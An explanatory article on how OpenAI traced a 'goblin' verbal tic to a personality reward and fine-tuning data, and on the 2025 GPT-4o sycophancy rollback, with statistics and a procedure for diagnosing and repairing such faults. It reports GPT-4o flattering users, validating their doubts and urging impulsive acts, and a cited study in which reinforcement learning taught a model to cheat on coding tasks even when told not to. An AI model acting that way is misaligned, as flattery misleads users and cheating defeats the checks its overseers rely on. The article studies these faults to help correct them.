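Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that if a general internet trend were the cause, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

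The instruction explained some of the playfulness, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model towards answers with high reward scores. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

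OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with answers that mention creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to score either kind of answer higher, and the datasets were independent, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. So the tendency is probably real, but the word itself may not have caused the higher scores. Playful answers may mention creatures more often and also deserve more points for playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical answers and score both versions.

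The role of human raters is also unclear. Mother Jones says human evaluators gave the high scores, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people, a model or both produced this reward.

### How the habit reached other conversations

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instruction, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. It also describes a feedback loop in which the next model learns the habit from earlier answers too, if the company reuses answers with goblins for fine-tuning (further training on examples). A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin".

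In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a habit spreads in small open models. They fine-tuned models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, then counted the mentions of goblins in the models' answers under other instructions.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the persona instruction | Goblins under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a persona instruction | 63.8% | 0.4% |
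| Only without any instruction | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First without an instruction, then with a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona alone hardly affected other conversations. This suggests that reusing goblin answers as ordinary fine-tuning data could have done more to spread the habit than the Nerdy training. But these models learned from examples, whereas the Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In another of the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on coding tasks under one instruction. The model cheated on 49.8% of tasks under that instruction and on 53.6% when instructed not to cheat. Both of OpenAI's explanations therefore remain plausible.

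### A repair that came too late for the next model

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy, even though GPT-5.5 never included that personality.

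Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The company added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This kind of instruction can reduce a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues took a model that accepted no harmful requests and trained it to accept them, which raised its acceptance rate to 100%. An instruction to refuse them lowered the rate to 26.2%.

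All of this is OpenAI's own account, published one day after Wired reported the Codex instruction. OpenAI gives percentages but few of the underlying counts, and nobody outside the company can repeat the reward audit or search the fine-tuning data. The order of events is believable, partly because it doesn't make the company look especially good. The causal explanation is less certain, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

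### Why reading would not have confirmed the rise

The few goblins the researcher had seen were enough to justify counting the word, but reading more answers would have been a very slow way to confirm the suspicion. OpenAI does not say how common the word was before GPT-5.1. If it appeared in one response in 10,000, a 175% rise would take it to 2.75 in 10,000. By the formula for comparing two shares, a team would need about 96,000 responses from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that change. On average, about ten responses in the first sample and 26 in the second would contain the word. Reading both samples at 30 seconds per response would take 1,600 hours.

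For "gremlin", the increase was smaller. From the same assumed starting point, confirming a rise of 52% would take about 730,000 responses per period.

A reviewer who read 1,000 responses written after the launch would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one mention of a goblin, and OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming.

If goblin mentions after GPT-5.1 were as concentrated as OpenAI later found, a reviewer would have had to read about 410 Nerdy responses, or about 32,000 other responses, for a 95% chance of seeing one. But nobody knew to focus on the Nerdy group until software had compared it with the others.

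### The update that testers found slightly off

In the second case, people noticed a problem before the launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

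Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of requests, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in tone and style. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

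OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

A New York Times investigation gives a partly different account. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. The two accounts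 differ on whether the testers identified the fault or only sensed one. In both, people had concerns, but users' approval outweighed them.

Approval is a particularly poor test for sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models' habits of speech and agreement, describes experiments with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings or return visits could therefore favour the more sycophantic model.

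OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the post gives no figures for the effect of each change. If it is right, even a careful review of each change could have missed the problem, because it arose only when the changes were combined.

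After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat personality and similar problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment before its release.

These are sensible changes, but the testers may look more reliable in hindsight than they would over many launches. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers find a model slightly off when nothing is wrong. If they do so for every second update, their warnings carry little information. A company can measure this by recording each tester's concerns before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

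### From complaint to repair

The two cases suggest a procedure that a smaller team could also follow:

1. Log vague complaints, along with the conversation, the date and the exact version of the model. A model's name isn't enough, since Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced a model in September 2026 without changing the name that developers use to reach it. Strange praise belongs in the log too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.
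2. Turn the complaint into something to count. "Overfamiliar" could become a list of pet phrases, or the share of answers that praise the user's question. The team should draw up the list from one set of conversations and count in another, because any phrase will look common in the conversations where somebody first noticed it.
3. Compare conditions, such as the old and new model, each personality, each language and each kind of request. OpenAI had a count in November, but its first connection to the cause came months later from comparing personalities.
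4. Search the training data for the pattern, and check whether any reward scores answers with it above answers without it. If the data came from a model, the team also needs to know which version wrote them.
5. Repair the cause, and list every model that has already started training on the affected data. Those models may need a temporary fix.
6. Repeat the count from the second step on the repaired model, in all the conditions and not just the one where the fault was worst.

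Complaints alone can't replace the second step. Wu and colleagues point out that complaints give no estimate of how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many conversations people have had, whether they complained or not.

A count can also mislead. If a new model's answers are 50% longer, any word has more chances to appear, so a rise of 175% per response would be a rise of only 83% per word. A change in the mix of users can also raise the count. With the concentration OpenAI found, doubling Nerdy's share of responses from 2.5% to 5% would raise total mentions by about 66%, even if the model had not changed. Comparing the same kinds of request and the same personalities avoids this error.

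Some uses of a word are also perfectly reasonable. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend two measures:

incidence = responses that contain the pattern / all responses;

unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one unnecessary or inappropriate use / all responses.

Suppose 30 of 10,000 responses mention goblins, and 12 of those are about fantasy games. A month after a popular new game comes out, 60 of 10,000 mention goblins, and 42 of those are about games. Incidence has doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, but unwarranted incidence, which excludes the responses about games, is still 0.18%. Software can calculate the overall incidence, but to measure unwarranted incidence, someone has to judge each use in context, and a second person has to judge some of the same uses.

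The later figures for sycophancy are encouraging. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes test results from OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early measurements, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But the commentary raises the concern that suppressing obvious flattery will, in time, produce a subtler kind. A test built around the old complaints could miss that, so people still need to talk to the repaired model without looking for a particular fault.

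### What filtering by word removes

The easiest way to fix a verbal tic is to delete every training example that contains the word, but this can remove legitimate uses too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. The search found frogs as well, but most of those uses were legitimate.

Suppose that 1,000 examples contain "goblin" and 800 of these are tics, while another 1,000 contain "frog" and only 100 are tics. Deleting all the "goblin" examples would lose one legitimate example for every four tics removed, but deleting all the "frog" examples would lose nine for every tic. A reviewer can see the difference by reading 100 random uses of each word, which takes an hour or two. If 90 of the 100 uses of "frog" are legitimate, the true share of legitimate uses is probably between 83% and 94%, so deleting every example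 that contains the word is clearly a bad idea.

A training example that contains a tic can still be useful. The answer about filthy ovens may have contained good cleaning advice, and an editor could keep that advice and remove the goblin. A more selective filter could delete an example only if the creature appears in the answer but not in the user's request. That would keep an answer about why frogs croak, but might still delete one about garden ponds that mentions frogs. A filter that simply searches for "pigeon" would remove explanations of the pigeonhole principle, a basic idea in mathematics.

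OpenAI does not say in its post how many examples it deleted or how many of them were sound. Losing sound examples could matter most for subjects that were already rare. If folklore and fantasy make up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, a goblin filter meant to cure a repetitive habit could remove much of that part.

Zhao and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't require deleting training data. They trained a model on goblin answers under one instruction and added a penalty for changing the answers it gave without any instruction. Under other instructions, the share of answers with goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in another. Goblins did not become rarer under the instruction used in training. A company that wanted to keep a playful personality could try this method, although it has been tested on goblins only in small models. Whichever repair a team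 chooses, it should check that the model can still write a decent goblin story when a user asks for one.
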